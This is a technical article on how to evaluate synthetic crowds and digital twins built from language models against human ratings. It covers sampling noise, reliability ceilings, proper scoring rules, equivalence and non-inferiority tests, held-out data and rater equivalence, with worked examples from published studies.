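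The correction mattered even more for unusual combinations of traits. Republican atheists had one of the higher raw errors, 0.277, but about 0.099 of this was the noise expected from a small group. The remaining 0.178 was lower than the error for a typical common combination. The raw error alone would support the common expectation that models fail on people who defy stereotypes. Among groups of at least 100 people, rarity and error were unrelated.

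Labelling projects have much smaller panels than surveys. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had four or five trained students label passages by the kind of solidarity or hostility towards migrants they express, with ten possible labels. For passages with at least three human labels, they compared the students' distribution with the votes of three language models. The average total variation distance was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between random splits of the students. Shuffling the model votes between passages raised the distance to 0.75.

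The models as a group therefore came close to human agreement, partly because of the design. Splitting four or five students into two groups leaves at least one group with only one or two people, so the human figure is very noisy. Single models were further away, at 0.57 to 0.59, partly because each gave only one label per passage, which cannot match a divided panel.

Models that scored close to the human score on single passages still produced inaccurate totals. They labelled too many passages as neutral and often mistook compassion for a sense of shared belonging. The sampling errors of individual students largely cancel out over thousands of passages, while a bias shared by all the models remains in the totals.

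### CrowdLLM's test samples

Lin and colleagues report no noise floor for CrowdLLM. The estimates below are not in their paper but are calculated from its published counts and scores.

Comments have 8.7 ratings on average and reading questions have 4.6, so testing on a fifth of the workers leaves about 1.7 ratings per comment and 0.9 per question. If those ratings are distributed at random, about 14% of comments have no test rating and 31% have exactly one, compared with 36% and 41% of reading questions.

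A distribution built from one rating puts 100% on a single answer. For the comment in the previous section, 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10% of people chose ratings 1 to 5, respectively. The table uses average Wasserstein distance to compare a perfect crowd with one that unanimously answers 2.

| Human ratings of the comment | Perfect crowd | Everyone answers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
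| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

A crowd with no variety beats a perfect crowd when each comment has one rating, and ties with it when each has two. Such a test is badly suited to measuring diversity, which CrowdLLM is supposed to add.

CrowdLLM still has the lowest distances in both studies, at 0.51 for offensiveness and 0.74 for difficulty, compared with 0.78 and 0.93 for persona prompting. Tiny samples of human ratings favour uniform crowds, so they probably do not explain CrowdLLM's lead over prompted crowds that vary less. But these figures do not show how close CrowdLLM is to the real distributions, because a score of 0.51 could be near the floor set by sampling error or well above it, depending on how much people disagree about the comments.

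The product ratings make a better test, because Lin and colleagues held out whole products and kept all their ratings. Beauty products have 25 ratings each on average. If we assume that a product's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, a perfect simulator would miss the average rating by about 0.8 × 1.2/√25, or 0.19 stars. CrowdLLM's error is 0.21, so a better simulator could hardly score visibly better on average ratings with these data.

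### The Zurich vote

The test set had 36 ballots with five votes each, so the 24 projects received 180 votes, an average of 7.5 per project. Without personas, a setup Lin and colleagues call zero-shot, the language model's predictions were off by an average of 11.92 votes per project.

That is what one ballot repeated 36 times would produce. Five projects would then get 36 votes each and the other 19 none. Let *S* be the number of human votes for those five projects. The simulated total is too high by 180 − *S* on the five and too low by 180 − *S* on the rest, so

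average error = (360 − 2*S*)/24

With *S* = 37, the result is 11.92. The published cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vote patterns match, also fits this explanation. Five projects picked at random would have received 37.5 human votes on average, so the model's favourites were no more popular with the voters than a random selection.

In the paper, random ballots have an average error of 5.00 and CrowdLLM has 4.00, but a fresh group of 36 people would also have some error. If a share *p* of people would choose a project, the difference between its vote totals in two groups of 36 has a standard deviation of √(2 × 36 × *p*(1 − *p*)). The average error is largest if all projects are equally popular, with *p* = 5/24. The standard deviation is then 3.4 votes and the average difference about 2.7. Real projects differ in popularity, which lowers the figure slightly. CrowdLLM's error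 is clearly above this level, so its match to the voters could still improve a good deal.

Random ballots are also a weak baseline because they add their own scatter to the error. A simpler baseline forecasts 7.5 votes for every project, and its root-mean-square error equals the standard deviation of the human totals. Lin and colleagues do not state that standard deviation, but it follows from the zero-shot results if the model did repeat one ballot. The squared errors add up to 24 × 15.41², or about 5,699, which must then equal 5 × 36² − 2 × 36 × 37 plus the sum of the squared human totals. The squared human totals therefore add up to about 1,883, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.7.

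CrowdLLM's root-mean-square error is 5.02, and its cosine similarity is 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the flat forecast. By both measures, CrowdLLM did slightly worse than the flat forecast, which uses no information about the projects. The margin is small enough that a different 36 voters might reverse it, but the test on 36 ballots gives no good evidence that CrowdLLM can tell popular projects from unpopular ones.

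### Ceilings for correlations

Many evaluators care less about exact percentages than about order, such as which product people like most. They correlate simulated averages with human averages across items. Sampling error in the human averages lowers this correlation, so even a perfect predictor scores below 1. The highest correlation a predictor could reach is called the reliability ceiling.

To estimate the ceiling, an evaluator splits the raters into two random halves, calculates each item's average in both halves and correlates the two sets of averages. The result, *r*, is the split-half reliability. It is too low for the full sample, which has twice as many people as either half. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

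reliability of the full sample = 2*r*/(1 + *r*)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the measured averages that reflects real differences between items. Its square root is the ceiling on a perfect predictor's correlation with those averages. A perfect predictor correlates more strongly with a human sample than a second sample of the same size does, because the second sample adds noise of its own.

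In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey by giving GPT-4.1 each person's profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions planned for 2026. The researchers registered these predictions in July 2026, before the new survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. The new survey had 1,161 participants.

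The table shows rank correlations across the questions. The rows on groups use the difference between two groups' answers to each question. The ceilings come from the two formulas, which are approximate for rank correlations.

| What the model had to rank | Human half against human half | Ceiling for a perfect predictor | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
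| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

For average answers, sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 0.71 and a perfect score. For the employment result, Bafna and colleagues' main text treats the split-half figure of 0.55 as the ceiling, so the model's 0.57 appears to reach the maximum. But by the formula in their appendix, a perfect predictor would score 0.84.

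The human ranking for employment is unreliable because only 51 respondents were unemployed. The ranking for ideology is also unreliable, because conservatives and liberals gave similar answers. They differed by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, and with 211 conservatives and 412 liberals, sampling error alone would typically produce a difference more than half that size.

Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 2024 survey answers, and this version did better on ideology. Its predictions correlated at 0.47 with one half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.35. A model can outscore real people because its predictions contain no sampling error from the 2026 survey, whereas both halves are equally noisy. A perfect predictor would reach √0.35, or 0.59, against one half, so 0.47 is possible, but it may be partly luck. The result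 loses statistical significance if any one of six questions is left out, and a similar model trained on 2025 answers reached only 0.09.

Good rankings can also hide large errors in the answers. The original model predicted that 85% of residents walk a few times a week, while the survey figure was 16%. Its distributions differed significantly from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions.

Dividing a measured correlation by its ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the human data. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) made this kind of correction in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a given situation. The correlations across societies between the models' answers and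 the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' repeated answers raised them only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

Sampling error explains even less of the gap between models and people in an experiment where participants list what an abstract word such as "justice" brings to mind. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) sorted the answers into categories such as emotions and word associations, then compared how often each category came up for each word. Human samples correlated with each other at more than 0.9, while the best of 21 models reached a correlation of 0.38 with the human data.

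### What 90% of human reliability means

A figure like the 90% reported for the simulated shoppers of Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs is the correlation between simulated and human product scores divided by the correlation between the scores of two human samples. It means that the simulation's ranking of the products agreed with a human sample's ranking nearly as well as another human sample's did. This is useful for a company that wants to drop its weakest ideas before paying for a survey.

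If two human samples correlate at 0.80, a simulation that reaches 0.72 scores 90%, the ratio of the two correlations. This does not mean that 90% of the answers were right, or that the simulated shoppers can do 90% of what a survey does. A perfect predictor would reach √0.80, or 0.89, and score 112%, so the simulation reaches only about 80% of the correlation that a perfect predictor would. With an unreliable human survey, a simulation could also score 90% by reaching 0.45 when the human samples correlate at 0.50, and it would be little help in choosing products.

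A correlation also ignores the level and spread of the answers. If every simulated shopper rated every product one point too high, the ratio would not change, but a forecast of how many people want the product would be far too high. The number of products also limits precision. With 57 surveys and a correlation of 0.72, the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.83, so the ratio in this example could be anywhere from 71% to 103%, even if the human figure of 0.80 were exact.

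### More items or more raters

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more raters per item. Suppose the budget pays for 10,000 ratings on a scale with five equally popular options, and the crowd's true distance varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Items × raters per item | Noise floor | Standard error from the choice of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
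| 100 × 100 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| 10 × 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.047 |

Adding items does not lower the floor, because small panels inflate the distance on every item. With total variation or Wasserstein distance, a thousand items with ten raters each give a very precise average, but that average is badly inflated. A hundred items with a hundred raters each is a better compromise for these distances.

Some scores are not inflated in this way. One is the rate at which the crowd's answer matches that of a randomly chosen person, which needs only one rater per item. Another is the corrected squared distance, which needs at least two. For a given number of ratings, the averages of these scores are more precise when the ratings are spread over more items, so using more items is better unless new ones are expensive to write.

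For correlations, whether to add respondents or questions depends on how reliable the human ranking already is. Bafna and colleagues had more than enough respondents to rank the average answers, but only 22 questions. When they resampled the questions, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 ran from 0.34 to 0.90. With 100 respondents per question, the ceiling on the correlation would still have been about 0.95, by the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula. The same total number of answers could then have covered about 255 questions and narrowed the interval to roughly 0.60 to 0.74. A local survey rarely has that many new questions to ask, but a test designed for synthetic crowds could.

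Measuring the gaps between conservatives and liberals more reliably requires more people instead. The survey would need nearly 10,000 respondents to raise the reliability of that ranking to 0.9. Adding only conservatives and liberals would be cheaper, since the comparison doesn't use moderates' answers.

Extra items help less if they resemble the ones already in the test. Eriksson and colleagues used 150 scenarios, which combine 15 behaviours with ten situations. They found that the models captured cultural differences better for behaviours that people consider vulgar, such as kissing in public settings. For GPT-5.4 the correlation was 0.51, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 0.65 when they resampled whole behaviours instead of single scenarios. Researchers would need ratings of new behaviours to estimate this correlation more precisely, since rating kissing in ten more situations would add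 little.

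## Held-out human raters as the reference

An evaluator can score the synthetic crowd against each human rater separately and then average the scores, instead of combining the human answers first. If six of ten raters find a comment offensive and four don't, a crowd that answers "offensive" scores 0.6, whereas it would score 1 against the majority label. Each rater has to be held out, because a crowd that has learned from someone's answers may simply repeat them.

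### Why one rater per item is enough

Resnick and colleagues prove that the averaged score estimates agreement with the population without bias, even if only one person rates each item. Suppose a randomly chosen person rates item *i*. That person gives answer *a* with probability *pᵢ(a)*, so

expected score on item *i* = sum over all answers *a* of *pᵢ(a)* × Score(*cᵢ*, *a*)

The right-hand side is the item's share of the subjective utility defined earlier. Expected values add, so the average over many items is also unbiased. The argument holds for any number of raters, but it fails if their ratings are combined into a majority label, because a panel's majority gives the popular answer more often than a random person does.

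Extra raters still make the estimate less noisy. With 100 items and one rater each, an agreement rate of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. If some items have more raters than others, the evaluator should average within each item first, or the heavily rated items will count for more.

The proof requires a score computed item by item, such as the rate of agreement, so it does not cover correlations. It also requires raters who are a random sample of the population of interest. Adding more raters from a different population makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its bias. Resnick and colleagues cite research in which algorithms that did well against labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers did worse against labels from other groups of raters.

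### The majority-answer trap

An unbiased estimate of agreement can still mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether a crowd resembles people. A random simulated participant and a random person give the same answer with probability

agreement = sum over all answers *a* of *p(a)* × *q(a)*

For a given *p*, this is highest when every simulated participant gives the most common human answer, and it rises with every step from the true split towards that unanimity. So with the ten readers of the comment, the unanimous crowd matched a person 60% of the time and the crowd with the true split only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

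Two random people also agree 52% of the time, so the unanimous crowd agrees with people more often than people agree with one another. This higher agreement is a sign that the crowd has too little variety, though a vendor could advertise it as better than human.

Squared error on a rating scale has the same weakness. The average squared gap between a random simulated answer and a random human answer is

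(difference between the two means)² + variance of the human answers + variance of the simulated answers

A perfect crowd therefore has twice the error of a crowd in which everybody gives the human mean. CrowdLLM's training penalizes a squared gap of this kind. Lin and colleagues average ten random draws per participant before calculating the gap, which cuts the penalty on random variation to a tenth but does not remove it.

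This problem doesn't arise if a product gives only one answer per item. A moderation tool meant to agree with as many readers as possible should give the majority's answer, and 60% is then its correct score.

### Scoring a whole distribution against one person

The evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring the crowd's whole distribution, *q*, with a proper scoring rule. The Brier score compares the crowd's share for each option with 1 if the human rater chose that option and 0 if not, then adds up the squared differences. Lower is better. A crowd that splits 60/40 between "offensive" and "not offensive" scores (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32 against a rater who says "offensive" and 0.72 against one who does not. Its average score over a human population with the same split is 0.48.

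For any one option, the person's choice is a random 1 or 0 with mean *p(a)* and variance *p(a)*(1 − *p(a)*). The expected squared difference between a fixed number and a random one is the squared distance to the mean plus the variance. Adding up the options gives

expected Brier score = sum of (*q(a)* − *p(a)*)² + sum of *p(a)*(1 − *p(a)*)

The last sum depends only on the people, so it is the same for every crowd scored on the same items. The expected Brier score therefore ranks crowds by their squared distance from the true distribution, even if we have only one rating per item and never observe that distribution.

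| Simulated answers (offensive / not) | Agreement with one person | Expected Brier score | Squared distance from 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 6 / 4 | 52% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 / 6 | 48% | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Small differences take many ratings to detect. On comments that split people 60/40, a crowd that answers 70/30 has an expected score only 0.02 worse than one that answers 60/40. With one rating per comment, an evaluator needs nearly 400 comments before that gap is twice its standard error. The unanimous crowd's gap reaches the same threshold with about 25 comments.

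Multiplying out the squares gives another way to calculate the same score:

Brier score = 1 + *S* − 2*A*

*S* is the chance that two simulated participants agree with each other, and *A* is the chance that a simulated participant agrees with the person. For the unanimous crowd, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1.2, or 0.80. A crowd's score improves when its members agree with people and worsens when they agree with each other, so unanimity is no longer an advantage.

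The Brier score ignores the order of the options. On a rating scale, the ranked probability score takes order into account by applying the Brier score at each cut-off (the share of answers at 1, at 2 or below, and so on) and adding up the results. It ranks crowds A, B and C from the earlier five-point example in the same order as Wasserstein distance does. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with people's distribution as the first argument, plus a constant, so it too becomes infinite if the crowd leaves out an answer that people give.

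All of this assumes that the evaluator knows *q*. A model that states percentages gives it directly, but a crowd of *m* simulated participants gives only an estimate, and the sampling error raises the expected score by the sum of *q(a)*(1 − *q(a)*)/*m*. The increase is largest for varied crowds and zero for unanimous ones. With one simulated answer per comment, the perfect crowd scores 0.96 and the unanimous crowd still scores 0.80, so the unanimous crowd again gets the better score. With three answers, the perfect crowd only ties with the one that answers 70/30.

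Simulated answers are easy to generate, so the simplest remedy is to generate more. Otherwise the evaluator can subtract the sum of *q̂(a)*(1 − *q̂(a)*)/(*m* − 1), where *q̂(a)* is the observed share of answer *a*. The formula with *S* and *A* already includes this correction if *S* counts only pairs of different participants. The correction is wrong if the customer will only ever receive *m* answers per item, because the sampling error is then part of what the customer gets.

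### Equivalence, non-inferiority and "no significant difference"

Deciding whether a model may replace a person requires comparing the model's score with the score a person would get, and setting a rule for how close the two scores must be.

Finding "no significant difference" between a model and a person is weak evidence that they match, because small samples often miss real differences. An equivalence test passes a model only if the data show that the difference, in either direction, is within a margin fixed in advance. A non-inferiority test checks only that the model is not worse by more than the margin, so a model that is better by more than the margin also passes.

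In the table, the difference is the model's agreement with people minus a person's agreement with people, in percentage points. The margin is 5 points.

| Difference (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (−12 to +4) | No | No | No |
| −2 (−3 to −1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +12 (+9 to +15) | Yes | Yes | No |

An evaluator who relied on statistical significance would accept the model in the top row, about which little is known, and reject the one in the middle row, which is almost as good as a person. The model in the bottom row could be a very accurate labeller or a crowd that always gives the majority's answer. It would suit someone buying labels but not someone studying public opinion.

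### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a non-inferiority test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate how well the model's answer agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out annotator's answer does.
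2. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the annotator's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of the model.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
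5. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The usual margin depends on whom the model would replace. Omar and colleagues give it as 0.10 for a crowd worker, 0.15 for an annotator with relevant skills and 0.20 for an expert. Experts cost more, so the test allows a larger loss when a model replaces them. That makes sense for a budget, but it also makes the margin widest where human judgment is usually most valuable.

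The majority-answer trap affects this test as well. Suppose a large panel splits 60/40 on every item. A model that always gives the majority's answer passes easily, because it does at least as well as any left-out annotator on every item, while the annotator does at least as well as the model on only 60%. If the model instead answers exactly like a random person, it and the annotator each do at least as well as the other on 76% of items, so the model relies entirely on the margin to win. With 100 items and a margin of 0.10, it would win against a given annotator only about 40% of the time, even before the correction for multiple tests. The test therefore favours a model that gives the typical answer over one that behaves like a person. Calderon and colleagues intend it for choosing annotators, and they offer a modified version for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

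### An equivalence test for mixed panels

A different approach is to put the model on the panel and see whether the panel's agreement changes. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) do this with a "Statistical Turing Test" in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. They calculate alpha for the human panel, then replace each person in turn with the model and average the alphas of the mixed panels. They repeat this on hundreds of random resamples of the items and test whether the average alphas of the human and mixed panels are equivalent, within a margin set as a fraction of the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people who rated the same items.

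He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini on film ratings from MovieLens and on judgments of whether politicians' statements were true, from PolitiFact. Alpha stayed at 0.199 when the model replaced one film rater, and the model passed. On the political statements, alpha was 0.098 for people and 0.100 for the mixed panels, but the model failed. The margin in that study averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030, so it was probably close to zero in some runs, and almost no model could have passed those.

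A more serious problem is that the test treats the resamples as independent observations, so its standard error shrinks as the number of resamples grows. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall with more resamples, which He and colleagues interpret as greater stability. But resampling the same 100 films more often adds no information about people, and a researcher could turn a narrow failure into a pass just by drawing more resamples.

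Large panels also make the test insensitive, because under He and colleagues' formula the effect of replacing one person shrinks in proportion to the size of the panel. In the 43-member PolitiFact panel, replacing one member's labels with random ones lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090.

### AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues designed their AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, for data in which different people rated different items. It ignores who gave which answer. Each round draws a random set of items with replacement and picks three human answers for each. It then creates a mixed panel by replacing one of the three answers with the model's, and calculates alpha for both panels. The model passes if the mixed panel's alpha, plus a margin, exceeds the human panel's alpha in at least about 95% of 300 rounds. This percentile rule avoids the problem with He and colleagues' p-values because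 extra rounds do not shrink the spread of the results.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The mixed panel may lose only 0.01 if people reach an alpha of 0.90, but 0.062 if they reach 0.38. When people hardly agree, the margin is so wide that useless models pass. In simulations with a human alpha below 0.05, a model that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs, which is why the recommended minimum alpha is 0.2.

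Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every medium, so there were 201 pairs of model and dataset, of which 71 passed with the standard prompt. Whether a pair passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model tested could replace a person in rating restaurant reviews, but none could in rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer seemed. On loneliness, people reached an alpha of 0.90, while the best mixed panel reached 0.61.

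In 49 of the 71 passing pairs, the model raised the panel's agreement. Higher agreement is good when a task has a correct answer. One image dataset came with true labels, and there the test gave the same result as a direct comparison of accuracy in 44 of 45 cases. For opinions, higher agreement may mean that the model fails to reflect real differences among people. Suppose half the items split people 80/20 and the other half 20/80. A panel of three people then has an alpha of 0.36. Replacing one of them with a model that always gives the majority's answer raises alpha to 0.52, and the model passes.

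Omar and colleagues therefore also offer an equivalence version, which rejects models that raise agreement by more than the margin. It needs far more data. In simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

They also suggest running the test separately within each group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all raters together, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Those failures were narrow, and a model that has to pass 13 tests is likely to fail one by chance. They are a reason to collect more data from that group, but they don't yet prove bias.

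### From one model to a crowd

All three tests are designed for a model that gives one answer per item. An evaluator could apply them to a synthetic crowd by submitting its majority label, but this only tests whether that label can replace one person's, and the crowd can pass regardless of how much its members disagree. Submitting a randomly chosen participant's answer instead tests whether that participant could pass for a person. Even if every participant could, the crowd as a whole might not resemble a human one.

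Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a set offensive. A program draws one answer per comment, with a 60% chance of "offensive", and has every simulated participant repeat it. Each participant then agrees with people as often as another person would. Replacing one human with one participant changes nothing on average, so no test of single replacements can detect a problem, however much data it has. Yet the simulated participants are unanimous on every comment, and on about 40% of comments they all give the minority's answer. In practice, synthetic crowds can have a milder form of this defect, because their participants share one language model and so share its leanings on each item.

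Comparing three rates of agreement reveals the defect. The figures are for comments that split people 60/40.

| Crowd | Two people agree | Person and participant agree | Two participants agree | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True split, independent answers | 52% | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Everyone repeats one random answer | 52% | 52% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Always the majority's answer | 52% | 60% | 100% | 0.32 |
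| Split of 40/60 | 52% | 48% | 52% | 0.08 |

The last column is the sum of the two outer rates minus twice the middle one. It is zero only if the crowd's distribution equals the human one on every item. Estimating all three rates requires two people and two simulated participants per item. Omar and colleagues leave a test of a model's whole distribution to future work, and an equivalence test on this quantity would be a natural candidate.

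### New people, new items or both

A held-out test shows only how well a synthetic crowd performs on whatever was left out of its training data. Lin and colleagues did not hold out the same kind of data in every CrowdLLM study.

| Study | Held out | Still in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness and difficulty | Workers | Other workers' ratings of the same items |
| Product ratings | Products | Ratings of other products, nearly all by other people |
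| Zurich vote | Voters | 144 ballots on the same 24 projects |

The labelling studies test how well CrowdLLM predicts new people's ratings of comments that already have ratings in the training data. Each comment had about seven training ratings, so an obvious baseline is a program that repeats them, but Lin and colleagues do not include one in their comparisons. A platform that wants to label new comments would learn more from a test on held-out comments.

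Indirect evidence suggests that CrowdLLM did not simply memorise the comments. Its error was about as low when Lin and colleagues trained it on 1% of the workers as when they used all the training data. Those workers supplied only around 100 ratings, covering at most about 100 of the 1,500 comments, so the system must have learned something more general, perhaps mainly how far the language model's ratings are too high or too low overall. If so, adding one constant and some random noise to the language model's answers might work nearly as well, which would be worth testing.

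In the Zurich study, dividing each project's votes on the 144 training ballots by four would probably have predicted its votes on the 36 test ballots better than CrowdLLM did. If the ballots were split at random, sampling error would make this forecast wrong by at most about 2.2 votes per project on average, compared with 4.0 for CrowdLLM. A city with 144 ballots on a list of projects does not need a synthetic crowd to predict the next 36, but it might need one for projects that nobody has voted on yet. Testing that use would mean holding out projects instead of ballots.

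The product study is the most demanding of the three. Its 11,154 reviews of beauty products came from 10,957 users, so holding out products also held out almost all of their reviewers. CrowdLLM's good results are evidence that it can handle new items and new people together, at least within one product category.

An evaluator can arrange such a test deliberately by holding out a fifth of the items and a fifth of the raters. The final test then uses only the new raters' answers to the new items. This leaves only about 4% of the data, or some 520 of the 13,036 offensiveness ratings. Ratings in which only the item or only the rater is new, another 32%, can show whether new items or new raters cause the errors. Near-duplicates, such as two sizes of the same shampoo, should stay on the same side of the split.

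### Prompts chosen on the test data

Data are no longer held out once a developer uses them to make a choice. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 100 test items with one rater each, and every prompt would agree with the population 60% of the time. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 69% on average by luck alone. In practice, similar prompts give similar answers, which reduces the inflation but does not eliminate it.

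The replacement tests are exposed to this problem. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, 95 of the 201 pairs passed with at least one of up to five prompting techniques, compared with 71 for the standard prompt. The best single technique, a majority vote over three prompts, passed 83. The other 12 passes depend on picking a different technique for each pair after seeing the results. The proof that the test wrongly accepts at most 5% of bad models assumes a prompt chosen independently of the test data, so it does not cover the figure of 95. The same caution applies to Calderon and colleagues' finding that at least one model passed with some prompt on nine of ten datasets. With six models and four prompting techniques, each dataset offered up to 24 chances to pass.

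Some of the additional passes are surely real, since prompts differ in quality. To find out which, a developer can divide the human data into three parts, one for training, one for choosing prompts and settings, and one for a single final test. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for their test, so many projects can set aside a second batch of that size.

Lin and colleagues describe only training and test data in their experimental setup. They report that they chose CrowdLLM's settings after extensive experiments across the datasets, and that Gemma 3 did better than three other language models in each study. If they made these comparisons on the test data, the published errors are somewhat too low. Choosing among a few options would hardly explain the large lead on beauty products, where CrowdLLM's error was 0.21 stars and the next best method's was 0.87. It could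 explain more of the lead on question difficulty, where CrowdLLM's error was 0.65 and the next best method's was 0.68.

### A person's own answers as the reference for a digital twin

A digital twin is supposed to answer like one particular person, so agreement with the population is the wrong standard for it. In *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Science News, September 2026), Gupta reported that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they imitate. The story is apparently based on *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which describes five systematic distortions in such twins.

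A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), gives figures for what seems to be the same study, by researchers at Columbia Business School. They gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including personality tests and financial decisions, then asked the people and their digital twins 164 new questions.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy (0 to 1) |
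|---|---|
| Everything | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| None, random answers | 0.629 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly above the 0.734 reached by a model given no information about the person. Most of the score comes from predicting how people in general answer, which is the majority-answer trap again. The full twins' answers also correlate only modestly better with the people's, at 0.197 compared with 0.145 for twins built from demographic facts. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

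People do not always repeat their own answers, so a twin that misses some of them may still be good. Researchers can estimate how many misses to expect by asking the same people the same questions again. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, describes a study that did this. Researchers from MIT and other institutions interviewed 54 people about subjects such as public healthcare and surveillance, then asked how they would respond in new situations. After two weeks, the participants gave the same answer as before 85.66% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched their answers 68.61% of the time.

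A twin's accuracy is easier to interpret alongside both its accuracy without interviews and the person's own consistency. GPT-4o matched 39.83% of the answers without the interviews and 63.11% with them, which closed about half of the gap to the people's own consistency. More interview material did not always help, and one open model's accuracy fell from 61.79% to 58.96% as it received more rounds.

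A twin can score higher than a person's retest rate. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 92% of the time, depending on mood. That person's answers on two occasions will match about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²), but a twin that always says "yes" will match the person's answer 92% of the time. This consistency is an advantage when the twin is used to predict what a customer will choose. It is a flaw when the twin is meant to behave like the customer in a simulation, so the evaluator should then also put each question to the twin twice and compare its repeat rate with the person's.

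The interval between the two sessions affects the result. After a day, people may remember what they said and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a year, many will have changed their minds, and a twin built from the old interviews would be wrong for a reason unrelated to the quality of the simulation. The questions matter too, because people repeat their answers about party loyalty far more reliably than those about a policy they have never considered. A retest should therefore use the questions on which the twin is judged.

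## How many people a synthetic crowd is worth

A manager can learn little from a Brier score of 0.40 about how many people a synthetic crowd could replace, so researchers have looked for ways to convert scores into numbers of people. One conversion counts raters per item, which suits a platform that pays three moderators to judge each comment. Another counts poll respondents, which suits someone estimating what a population thinks. The two conversions can give very different numbers for the same crowd.

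### Rater equivalence

Resnick and colleagues define a system's rater equivalence as the smallest panel of people whose combined judgment scores as well as the system does. To estimate it, an evaluator needs several human ratings per item and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one rater at random for each item as the evaluation rater, whose answer serves as the reference.
2. Draw a benchmark panel of *k* people from the remaining raters, combine their answers into a forecast, and score it against the evaluation rater.
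3. Repeat this for many random splits (Resnick and colleagues use up to 200) and average the scores.
4. Do the same for panels of one, two, three and more people. Plotted against panel size, the averages form the power curve.
5. Score the system against the same evaluation raters, and read off the panel size at which the curve reaches that score.

Rater equivalence doesn't have to be a whole number. A value of 1.96 corresponds to using two raters for 96% of the items and one for the rest. With ten ratings per item, the curve ends at nine people, so a system that beats every panel has a rater equivalence of at least nine.

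The number also depends on how the evaluator combines the panel's answers. Suppose half of the comments each offend 80% of people, and the other half each offend 20%. The simplest forecast is the panel's raw split, which is 100% if the panel is one person who says "offensive". But the next person would agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so 68% is the better forecast. The table gives the expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

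| People on the panel | Raw split | Best possible forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.435 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.366 |

A synthetic crowd that scores 0.400 is worth four people by the first method and 2.2 by the second. The raw split overstates the crowd's worth because it leaves out some of the information in the panel's answers. With a panel of one person, the raw split does even worse than always forecasting 50% without asking anyone.

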